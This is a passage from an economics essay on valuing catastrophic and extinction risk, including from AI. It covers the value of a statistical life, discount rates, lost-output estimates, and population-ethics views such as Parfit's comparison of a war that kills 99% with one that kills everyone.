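- Prevention can remove at most half of it.
- A year's entire gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that half.
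- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.
- Later generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. A straight-line approximation gives 40%, but Jones rejects it because it isn't valid for such large sums. If the risk is 0.5%, the best spending level falls to 8.3%. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

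Jones drew all the main assumptions at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average thus hides disagreement about whether prevention works. His spending figures also can't serve as the size of a bond because, unlike H, they depend on how well precautions work. He values the harm itself at the VSL, which he takes from government agencies.

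### How much risk growth could justify

One can also weigh the harm against the benefits of the activity that causes it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth from AI. People who would refuse even a tiny risk of extinction for great wealth must put an enormous value on the lives at stake.

In a simple case, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because a 10% gain in consumption then outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, then under logarithmic utility that value rises by 0.1 years' consumption each year as people get richer. They should therefore stop after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33%. Under the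 more sharply curved utility function that Hall and colleagues used, the value of life rises faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

Jones finds that the acceptable risk can be relatively large if AI also cures diseases, because extra years of life don't lose their appeal as quickly as extra consumption does. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting the economy grow without AI as well. People then give up less by refusing AI, so the case for accepting a high risk is weaker.

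Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who acts for humanity after AI has taken over all production. They try growth rates from 5% to 40% a year and discount rates (which reduce the weight of future benefits) from 0.2% to 5%. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up at least 69% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 87.5%.

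These results follow a close relative of the large-risk formula:

x = 1 − exp(−d(v + g/ρ))

Here v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The published 87.5% requires a v of about 10.8. If v is six, as Hall and colleagues assumed, the 87.5% falls to 80%, and the lowest figure falls from 69% to 50%. The planner would still make a huge sacrifice, but about half of the exponent in the central case comes from expecting 30% growth forever.

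Their results on acceptable risk are much more fragile. They ask what chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept for 30% growth instead of 1.75%. The answer depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has θ = 1, and they prefer higher values. The last two columns below are calculated from their model.

| θ | Acceptable risk, as published | Value of a year of life that this implies | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
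|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

The huge implied values come from where Growiec and Prettner set the zero of utility, the point at which life is no better than death. They describe it as a subsistence minimum, but their tables fit current consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone living on $50,000 a year, the minimum would be about a dollar a year. Where zero is set matters little when θ is 1. When θ is 1.5, a year of life is worth 430 years' consumption, so the same person with 40 years left would have a VSL of more than $800 million, compared with $30 million for the highest of EPA's 26 estimates.

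Growiec and Prettner's central conclusion, that the planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%, therefore doesn't follow from what people pay for safety. The alternative limit of 16% may strike most readers as reckless. That limit is based on the assumption that the promised growth arrives and never ends, and on a discount rate of 3% a year. Growiec and Prettner warn that a single parameter governs both caution about risk and patience over time, and that applying it to extinction is untested. A regulator who took H from their preferred θ would get a bond about 70 times as large as one based on the VSL.

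### Several catastrophes at once

The formulas so far treat one risk in isolation. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), showed that this can lead to bad decisions when a society faces several large risks. The benefit of removing one catastrophe depends on which others remain and how much the society has already spent on them.

Suppose there are two separate threats, each with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and V/c is 200. Under the large-risk formula, people would give up 63% of a year's consumption to remove either one. They can't give up 126% to remove both, and the formula gives 86% for the pair. If removing each threat costs 45% of consumption, either project is worth buying on its own. But buying both would cost 90%, which is more than the 86% they are worth together, so people would be worse off than if they had done nothing. The right choice is to remove only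 one threat.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck extended their analysis from lost consumption to lost lives. The difficulty affects bonds whenever several companies can cause the same disaster. Suppose ten developers each add a 0.1% risk of extinction. People would require compensation of 22% of a year's consumption per person for each risk taken separately, or 221% for all ten. For the combined risk of about 1%, they would require 639%. A regulator who priced each developer alone would therefore set the total at about a third of what the victims would require. If the regulator instead used people's willingness to pay to avoid the risks, the total would be too high, at 181% for the ten risks priced separately compared with 86% for all of them together.

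### Weitzman's value of civilization

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up now to secure one more unit in an uncertain future, an approach that doesn't count deaths. The answer depends on how likely consumption is to collapse and how much an extra dollar would be worth to the survivors.

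He showed that the answer can be infinite if the probability of disaster has a fat tail, meaning that it falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. For example, each tenfold fall in consumption might be a tenth as likely as the one before. If θ is 2, each of those falls also makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar compared with today | Chance × value |
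|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each further row adds ten times as much as the one before it, so the total has no limit. The rarest and worst outcomes make up most of the total, although nobody has data on them. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

To get a finite answer, he put a floor under consumption and tied it to a parameter that resembles the VSL but applies to civilization as a whole. With θ = 2, a fall from normal consumption to a fraction f of it is as bad as losing 1/f − 1 years of normal consumption. If losing civilization is as bad for each person as losing 200 years' consumption, the floor is 1/201, and the table stops soon after its second row. If it is as bad as losing 2,000 years' consumption, the floor drops to 1/2,001 and the total rises about tenfold. The total grows in proportion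 to the assumed value of civilization, so it is infinite only if that value is infinite.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of total ruin. In practice, people accept small risks of death for modest benefits when they cross roads or board planes. Nordhaus also objected that a society can learn that a disaster is developing and change course. This objection is stronger for slow warming than for a catastrophe that unfolds within days.

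Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once an analyst caps the value of an extra dollar, the total is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify just as much spending. The shape of the tail then matters less than the chance of a very bad outcome and where the analyst sets the cap.

Both replies refute the claim that society should pay without limit, but neither provides a better value for civilization. Wage studies can't provide one either, because no worker has ever accepted extra pay for a measured chance of ending civilization. A regulator can't get H for a global collapse from Weitzman's theorem, because the theorem requires the value of civilization as an input.

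## Pricing lost output, and what the discount rate does to it

Another way to price a catastrophe is by the goods and services that the world would stop producing. Statisticians already count these in dollars as GDP, so the method requires neither a price for a life nor a value for civilization. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) projects world GDP for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, or $222.8 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The market-rate figure is easier to compare with a bond, because a company has to raise its bond in dollars at those rates, but it understates what people in poorer countries would lose.

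### Disasters that last a few years

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, October 2020) estimated what COVID-19 would cost the United States, assuming that the country would largely contain the disease by the autumn of 2021.

| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 2020–2030 | Fall in official GDP projections | $7.6 trillion |
| Deaths | 625,000 × $7 million | $4.4 trillion |
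| Lasting illness | 3.2 million survivors × 1/3 × 35% of $7 million | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million people × $20,000 | $1.6 trillion |

The total, $16.1 trillion before rounding, was about 90% of a year's American GDP. Lost output made up slightly less than half.

Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* has the yearly figures behind the first row. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, lowered its GDP projections between January and July 2020. Cutler and Summers added up the gaps between the two projections for all eleven years without discounting the later ones. Discounting would have changed the total little, from $7.6 trillion to $6.9 trillion at 3% a year or $6.2 trillion at 7%.

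The forecast was too low for deaths and too high for lost output, its two largest items. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) counts a million deaths by May 2022, far more than forecast, while output recovered faster than the Budget Office had expected. The total also depends heavily on the method used. A million deaths would cost $7 trillion at Cutler and Summers's price per death, but Silva and colleagues arrived at $3.57 trillion by combining the effect on national income growth with a value for the lives lost.

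*The Economic Cost of Long COVID* (Cutler, 2022) raised the earlier estimate for lasting illness from $2.6 trillion to $3.7 trillion. The old figure covered only lost health, while the new one also includes about $1 trillion of lost earnings and $0.5 trillion of medical spending. Using the new figure in the 2020 total could count some lost earnings twice, because they may already be part of the lost GDP. In an interview for *Harvard economist on the costs of long COVID* (2022), Cutler said that the $16 trillion total still looked about right. If so, that is partly because its errors happened to offset each other.

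The COVID-19 estimates measure the loss from a pandemic already under way, while *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) estimates the average yearly loss from influenza pandemics. That loss is about $500 billion, or 0.6% of world income, with 720,000 expected deaths a year, and most of it comes from rare, severe pandemics. Studies that counted only lost income had found about $80 billion. Lost income accounts for about half of the total loss in a mild pandemic but only about 15% in a severe one, so GDP becomes a worse measure of the loss as a disaster becomes deadlier.

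The other $420 billion comes to about $580,000 per death, far below the OECD's world average VSL of $2.7 million. One reason is that Fan and colleagues expect 71% of the deaths to occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries. They also leave out nonfatal illness.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has modelled imagined disasters with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Its figures measure the GDP lost over five years against a baseline forecast. According to its *Research methodology*, each figure is an average across three levels of severity, weighted by their probabilities. The last column below is calculated from the baseline implied by the pandemic scenario, about $650 trillion over five years.

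| Scenario | Average loss over five years | Share of five years' world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| War that disrupts trade routes | $14.5 trillion | 2.2% |
| Human pandemic | $13.6 trillion | 2.1% |
| Economic stagnation | $5.2 trillion | 0.8% |
| Food and water shortages | $5.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| Cyberattack on a payment system | $3.5 trillion | 0.5% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | 0.4% |
| Volcanic eruption | $1.6 trillion | 0.2% |

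A full-value bond would have to cover more than the average loss. The most extreme war in *Lloyd's geopolitical conflict scenario sees global economy exposed to $14.5tn loss* (2024) costs $50 trillion. The worst solar storm costs $9.1 trillion, according to Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. The worst pandemic in *Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) costs $41.7 trillion, which is only 6.4% of world GDP over the period. The economy recovers from all of these disasters, and none comes close to a global collapse.

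Lloyd's also multiplies each loss by its probability. For the pandemic, this gives an expected loss of $396 billion over five years, which implies a probability of about 2.9% in that period. The expected loss per year is $79 billion, almost exactly what the earlier studies of lost income found. The food shock in *Lloyd’s new data tool highlights vulnerability of the global economy* (2023) would cost $5 trillion, much less than the pandemic, but its expected loss would be larger if its probability within five years were above about 8%. The amount of a full-value bond, however, depends only on the size of the loss.

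The cyberattack in *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* is the closest of these to what an AI agent might do. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents directly in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They warn that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. After the September 11 attacks, the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. A regulator would have to decide whether H includes the losses caused by frightened insurers and investors after the event. On these figures, including those losses makes the bond tens of times larger.

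### Adding lost output to lost lives

GDP omits most of what people mind about a disaster: deaths, pain, grief and the loss of unpaid work such as caring for children. It also measures what an economy produces in a year, not what it owns. If a city burns down, the lost buildings don't reduce GDP directly, and rebuilding them raises it.

Adding the VSL of everyone who died to their lost output counts some losses twice, because what people will pay for safety partly reflects the value they place on their own future consumption. Suppose a 45-year-old would have earned $60,000 a year for another 20 years and spent it all on herself. Her VSL of $14.2 million already includes what that spending was worth to her, so adding $1.2 million of lost output counts it again. Only the part of a person's output that would have gone to other people, through taxes or support for their children, is a separate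 loss.

Cutler and Summers mostly avoid counting the same loss twice, because the output they count was lost mainly by survivors who couldn't work or had nowhere to spend money. About 79% of the deaths in their appendix were among people aged 65 or older, most of whom had presumably retired. In a disaster that killed much of the workforce, the overlap would be large. An extinction would leave no survivors to bear a separate loss of output, so the consumption of everyone now alive should be counted in either the VSL total or the output total, but not both.

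### Output lost forever

Five years of lost output cannot exceed five years of GDP. To price a permanent loss, the analyst has to add up infinitely many years of lost output, usually by finding the present value, which is the sum that would replace that output if invested today.

Suppose a fund holds P dollars and earns interest at a rate r. It has to pay out Y at the end of the first year, and each later payment must be larger by a rate g, because the lost output would have grown. The payments can continue forever if the fund itself grows at g after each payment:

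(1 + r)P − Y = (1 + g)P

Solving for P gives the present value:

P = Y/(r − g)

The formula works only if r is greater than g. The table uses $100 trillion for Y, a round figure somewhat below current world GDP, and the last column assumes 2% growth.

| Gap between r and g | Output lost forever | Output lost for 50 years, then fully restored |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $2 quadrillion | $1.8 quadrillion |
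| 1 point | $10 quadrillion | $3.9 quadrillion |
| 0.1 points | $100 quadrillion | $4.8 quadrillion |
| 0 | No limit | $4.9 quadrillion |

The choice of gap changes the result by a factor of less than three if a collapse lasts 50 years, but by far more if it is permanent. For a permanent collapse, output lost more than a century from now makes up less than 1% of the total with a gap of 5 points, but about 90% with a gap of 0.1 points. Evidence on whether a damaged civilization would recover could therefore narrow the range for H more than any refinement of the interest rate.

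Even a small permanent loss can outweigh a large temporary one. In July 2020, the Congressional Budget Office still expected American GDP in 2030 to be $247 billion below its earlier forecast. If that gap had lasted forever and grown with the economy, it would have been worth about $12 trillion in 2030 at a discount rate two points above the growth rate. That is more than all the losses in the preceding eleven years. A permanent slowdown in growth can also be very costly. At a 4% discount rate, a fall from 2% to 1.5% costs ten years of world output, or $1 quadrillion.

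The formula has two flaws that push in opposite directions. One is that it counts investment twice, because investment matters to people by raising later output, which the formula also counts. Investment is roughly a quarter of world output, so a stricter version that used only consumption would cut every total by about a quarter.

The formula's other flaw is that it values every lost dollar equally, as the simple VSL product does. With logarithmic utility, losing half of all consumption forever is 1.4 times as bad as the formula implies, and losing nine-tenths is 2.6 times as bad. If θ is 2, so that the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises, these losses are 2 and 10 times as bad as the formula implies. For a severe collapse, this flaw matters more than the double-counting of investment.

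Valuing the deaths of everyone alive at the OECD's world-average VSL gave a total of $22 quadrillion, about 175 times world GDP in 2026. Lost output reaches the same total when the gap is about 0.57 points. The match would be a coincidence, since the output total includes everything that later generations would have produced and the VSL total includes only people living now.

### The Ramsey rule

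The gap depends on where r comes from. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave the standard answer in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). In modern notation,

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. With a constant population and a steady savings rate, it is also the growth rate of output. η measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. It is the same as the earlier θ, but different from the η in Jones's model of prevention. At 2% growth, people are twice as rich after 35 years. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to them if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. So even someone who cares equally about everyone has a reason to discount future dollars.

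The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference, which discounts well-being simply because it comes later. At a δ of 1%, the happiness of someone living a century from now counts 37% as much as the same happiness today.

Subtracting g from both sides gives the gap in the present-value formula:

r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

If η is 1, growth drops out and the gap equals δ. The price of a permanent collapse then depends entirely on how much less the future should count simply because it comes later.

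Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about which discount rate to use for climate policy. Stern led a review for the British government in 2006, and Nordhaus published a critique of it in 2007. The table applies their assumptions and the British Treasury's to a permanent loss of $100 trillion a year.

| | δ | η | g | r | Gap | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.1 points | $100 quadrillion |
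| British Treasury | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | 1.5 points | $6.7 quadrillion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 3.5 points | $2.9 quadrillion |

Stern followed Ramsey, who called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones. On this view, a person's date of birth is no better a reason for ignoring her suffering than her place of birth. People are impatient about their own lives, but that does not give them the right to discount anyone else's.

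Nordhaus thought a discount rate should fit how people actually save and what their investments earn. If ordinary investments return 5.5%, a society that spends its money on projects returning 1.4% leaves its descendants poorer than if it had made the ordinary investments. In an example close to the present problem, he supposed that scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would cut consumption by 0.1% from the year 2200 onward, forever. Stern's method implies that people today should give up more than half of a year's world consumption to remove it. Nordhaus took this as proof that the method was wrong.

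His example is persuasive against a δ near zero in a model where growth continues regardless, but his argument from investment returns is weaker for the worst harms. Investment can compensate later generations for a warmer climate by leaving them richer, but a global collapse would destroy much of the investment, and nobody would be left after extinction to receive the returns. The growth term, ηg, normally justifies discounting because later people will be richer, but the survivors of a collapse would be poorer than people today. If consumption fell by 2% a year, η were 2 and δ were 1%, the Ramsey rate would be −3%, and a dollar would be worth more in the future than now.

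The disagreement has narrowed somewhat since then. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts. Their median answer for δ was 0.5%, and the most common was zero. Their median long-term discount rate was 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The choice of rate within that range matters much more for a permanent loss of output than for a railway. If the lost output would have grown at 1.5% a year, its present value is $6.7 quadrillion at a 3% rate and $20 quadrillion at 2%, and it has no upper limit at 1%.

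### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Stern did allow one reason for a positive δ, the possibility that later generations will never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit a century from now has only about a 90% chance of reaching anyone. Multiplying each year's benefit by the chance that someone is there to enjoy it has the same effect as discounting at 0.1% a year. Someone with no pure time preference in Ramsey's sense can accept this, because it treats later people's lives as equally valuable but uncertain.

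The British Treasury's δ also has two parts, 0.5% for impatience and 1% for catastrophe. The 1% includes upheavals that would make a project worthless without killing everyone, so it is too high for discounting the value of civilization as a whole. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would mean a 63% chance within a century.

Including extinction risk in the discount rate means that a higher risk lowers H, which is a problem when the bond is supposed to cover extinction. If η is 1 and people discount only for the risk of extinction, H is Y divided by that yearly risk. At a risk of 0.1%, H is $100 quadrillion. If reckless companies raise the risk permanently to 1%, H falls to $10 quadrillion, and each company can cite the danger from the others to argue for a smaller bond.

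The arithmetic is correct, since a civilization that will probably end soon has less to lose. But using it to set bonds rewards those who create the risk, because the danger they add reduces H and therefore the size of their bonds. A regulator could avoid this by letting only natural hazards, such as asteroids, reduce H, and excluding every risk that the bonds are meant to control.

### Official discount rates

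American agencies use discount rates of 3% and 7%, which come from Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in 2003. The lower rate approximates what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the higher one approximates the pre-tax return on private investment. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced them with a 2% rate that falls further for effects in the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version, which lets agencies run an extra test at a lower rate for effects on later generations.

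The British Treasury publishes its discount rates in the *Green Book*, its guide to evaluating public projects. The 2003 edition cut the main rate from 6% to 3.5%. In the 2022 edition, 3.5% applies to the first 30 years, and the rate then falls in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5% because the Treasury leaves out the growth term. It assumes that an extra year of healthy life, unlike an extra dollar, doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

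Officials chose these rates for projects such as roads and flood defenses, and they behave badly when a loss lasts forever. The IMF's April tables put world growth at 2.6% in 2026 at market exchange rates. Its headline growth rate, which gives more weight to poorer countries, was 3.1% in the October forecast, as Khaleej Times (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. If either rate continued forever, a permanent loss of $100 trillion a year would have these present values:

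| Discount rate | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.3 quadrillion | $2.6 quadrillion |
| 3% | $25 quadrillion | No limit |
| 2% | No limit | No limit |

Nobody should project this year's growth forever, but doing so shows how sensitive the result is to the growth estimate when the discount rate is low. At 3%, one measure of this year's growth gives a large but finite loss, while another gives an infinite one. A company told to post a bond on this basis would have good grounds to sue.

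### Averaging over uncertain rates

Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that the average of the rates is the wrong average for a regulator to use when experts disagree about the discount rate. One example is a single loss of $100 trillion in 200 years, where the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding at rate r, the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar in t years, is exp(−rt).

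| Method | Discount factor | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 1% | 0.135 | $13.5 trillion |
| Rate of 7% | 0.00000083 | $83 million |
| Average of the two factors | 0.068 | $6.8 trillion |
| Average rate of 4% | 0.00034 | $34 billion |

The loss is equally likely to be worth $13.5 trillion or $83 million today, so its expected present value is about $6.8 trillion. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives $34 billion, about 200 times less, although nobody in the example believes the rate is 4%. The high rate makes the distant loss negligible, so almost all of the expected value comes from the low rate. The low rate matters more as the wait gets longer, so the single rate that gives the same expected present value falls from 3.6% for a loss in 10 years to 1.7% for one in 100 years and 1.35% for one in 200 years.

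This is one reason for a schedule of falling discount rates like the one in Britain's *Green Book*. Under that schedule, the $100 trillion loss has a present value of about $580 billion, compared with $91 billion at a constant 3.5%.

Weitzman's argument assumes that the discount rate is unknown but constant over time. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 7% each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the loss would be worth about $37 billion, close to the result for a constant 4%. Real interest rates tend to stay high or low for long periods, which supports his argument, though nobody has data on whether they do so for centuries.

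Christian Gollier raised a deeper objection in 2004. He calculated the future value of a dollar invested today rather than the present value of the loss. Over 200 years, that dollar grows to $7.39 at 1% and to $1.2 million at 7%, or about $600,000 on average, so $166 million invested today would be expected to cover the whole $100 trillion loss. The same two rates give $6.8 trillion or $166 million, depending on whether the analyst averages present values or future values.

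Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Both simple averages ignore how much people need the money in each case. The investment pays off enormously only if returns are high, and people are then likely to be rich anyway. Once they allowed for this, both calculations gave a rate that falls over time toward the lowest possible one. Weitzman's conclusion therefore holds, although his original averages need adjusting.

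The same reasoning makes a permanent loss harder to price. If the gap between r and g is equally likely to be 5 points or 0.1 points, the expected present value of losing $100 trillion a year is the average of $2 quadrillion and $100 quadrillion, or $51 quadrillion. Using the average gap of 2.55 points would give only $3.9 quadrillion. If there is any chance that the gap is zero, the expected value is infinite. A regulator who wants a finite H has to rule out gaps below some minimum, and most of the total then depends on that minimum and its probability.

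## Counting the people who would have lived

The $22 quadrillion total for the deaths of everyone alive leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Including them can make the harm from extinction thousands of times larger. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* gives a simple example based on a report by the Global Challenges Foundation, which estimated that humanity could expect to last another 50 million years. That is long enough for 3 quadrillion more people to be born. If each of their lives is worth $50,000, the loss is

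3 quadrillion × $50,000 = $150 quintillion

or more than a million years of world GDP at its 2026 level.

The article also reports that the science writer Bryan Walsh used this figure to conclude that spending up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid extinction would make economic sense. An asteroid big enough to cause extinction hits Earth about once in 20 million years, a yearly chance of 0.000005%. But 0.000005% of $150 quintillion is $7.5 trillion, and the larger figure results from dropping the percent sign. Even the correct figure is about 6% of world GDP. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also counted all future lives, but he added that ordinary values per life would justify $16 billion to $32 billion a year for asteroid defense even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. Most of the gap between that range and $7.5 trillion comes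 from counting people not yet born.

### How many people could follow

About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021). The number still to come depends on how long humanity lasts, how many people can live at once and whether they stay on Earth. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ people.

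Far more people could live if humanity settled space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people would be alive at once. He also supposed that future minds could run on computers. A computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸.

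*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses six scenarios from Newberry. The table shows four of them alongside the other estimates. "Digital" means conscious computer programs count as people.

| Future | Lives | At $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Earth for 1 million years, 10 billion lives a century | 10¹⁴ | $5 quintillion |
| Earth for 50 million years (Global Challenges Foundation) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | $150 quintillion |
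| Earth for 1 billion years, 1 billion people at a time (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | $500 quintillion |
| Earth for 1 million years, digital | 10¹⁸ | $5 × 10²² |
| Solar System for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | $5 × 10³¹ |
| Milky Way for 10 trillion years, digital | 10⁴⁵ | $5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Accessible universe, digital (Bostrom) | 10⁵² | $5 × 10⁵⁶ |

The estimates span 38 orders of magnitude, far more than estimates of the VSL do.

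Someone unsure which future to assume might take a probability-weighted average, but the largest scenario determines almost all of it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves the average. If the baseline is 10 billion people a century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies the average by 100. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. If someone else puts that chance at 0.001%, the average falls by nine-tenths, and no evidence could settle which estimate is right.

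Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the number of future people is at least 10²⁴. Because they don't want their case to rest entirely on tiny chances of enormous futures, they also test it with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. It is the most defensible of the three for sizing a bond, if only because a regulator could hardly require a company to post money against the loss of future space settlements.

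### A price for someone who may never exist

A person who may never exist has no money and makes no choices, so no wage study or survey can measure how much she values her life. She also doesn't face a risk of death, because if humanity ends before her time, she will never be born.

The $50,000 could stand for what people alive today would give up so that one more person lives later. Researchers could at least survey people about that. People care about their descendants, but those now alive could never pay $150 quintillion, so multiplying $50,000 by the number of future lives can't describe their willingness to pay.

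The dollar value of a future person's life could instead be what she would pay for it once she had it. That amount assumes she exists, so we can't use it to decide whether it would be a loss if she never did. It also depends on her income, which nobody knows.

The price makes most sense as a moral weight that a planner assigns. A planner who gives future people the same weight as present ones has no reason to value a future life at $50,000 when the OECD's world average VSL is $2.7 million. At the OECD figure, the 3 quadrillion lives come to about $8,100 quintillion. Barrett (2017), who studied the value of research on global catastrophes, avoided pricing lives by measuring how much risk each dollar of research removes. He thought that equating lives with dollars might be inappropriate at that scale.

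Discounting can eliminate nearly all of the $150 quintillion. Three quadrillion births over 50 million years average 60 million a year, worth $3 trillion a year at $50,000 each. At a 3% discount rate, $3 trillion a year forever has a present value of $100 trillion, less than one year's world GDP. Reaching $150 quintillion therefore requires zero pure time preference as well as a moral weight for possible people.

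### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion years.

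In a world of 8.2 billion people, a catastrophe that kills everyone causes 82 million more deaths than one that kills 99%. At the OECD's world average value per life, those deaths add $220 trillion, about 1% of the loss from the first 99%. Whether to also count the trillions of people who would otherwise have lived depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

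On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, added up over everyone who ever lives, so creating a happy person is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to an existing person's life. This supports Parfit's answer and the $150 quintillion figure.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. A person who is never born suffers no loss, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people who are alive at the time. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, worked out what remains. He took a world of 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5:

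7.6 billion × (70.5 − 38) = 247 billion years of life

At $2.7 million per person, the loss comes to $20.5 quadrillion, or $83,000 for each lost year. The person-affecting figure is the ordinary VSL total for a slightly smaller population. Lewis calls his method naive, and it does understate the loss, since people who have reached 38 can expect on average to live past 70.5.

He then asked whether preventing extinction would still be worth the money. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, which spending $1 billion a year could reduce to 0.99%. The cost per year of life saved averaged $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. This is cheaper than extra health spending in rich countries but more expensive than the best global health charities. The risk and the effect of the spending are both guesses, and a tenfold error in either changes the cost about tenfold.

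Some person-affecting views also count people who will exist whatever anyone does now. On these views, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills, although none of them is alive today. On a view that counts only people alive now, the loss from extinction would be smaller the later extinction happened.

The person-affecting figure can be large. Bostrom made almost the same calculation as Lewis, with 40 lost years for each of 6 billion people, but he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space. If everyone alive had a 1% chance of living for another million years, each of them would lose an expected 10,000 years to extinction, about 300 times Lewis's 32.5. That chance also gives people a reason to want technology sooner, since those who die before it arrives will miss the benefits.

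Critical-level views lie between the total and person-affecting views. On the total view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Many philosophers find this repugnant, and critical-level views avoid it. They value an extra life at its well-being, u, minus a fixed level, c, so the life improves the world only if u exceeds c. Suppose $50,000 represents all the well-being in an average future life. Each life then adds $5,000 if c is 90% of that well-being, but subtracts $5,000 if c is 110%, even though the person living it is glad to be alive.

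The table applies these views to Parfit's two wars. It values each present life at $2.7 million and each of the 3 quadrillion future lives at $50,000, and assumes that the survivors of the 99% war soon rebuild the population.

| View | War that kills 99% | War that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting (people alive now) | $21.9 quadrillion | $22.1 quadrillion |
| Total | $21.9 quadrillion | $150 quintillion |
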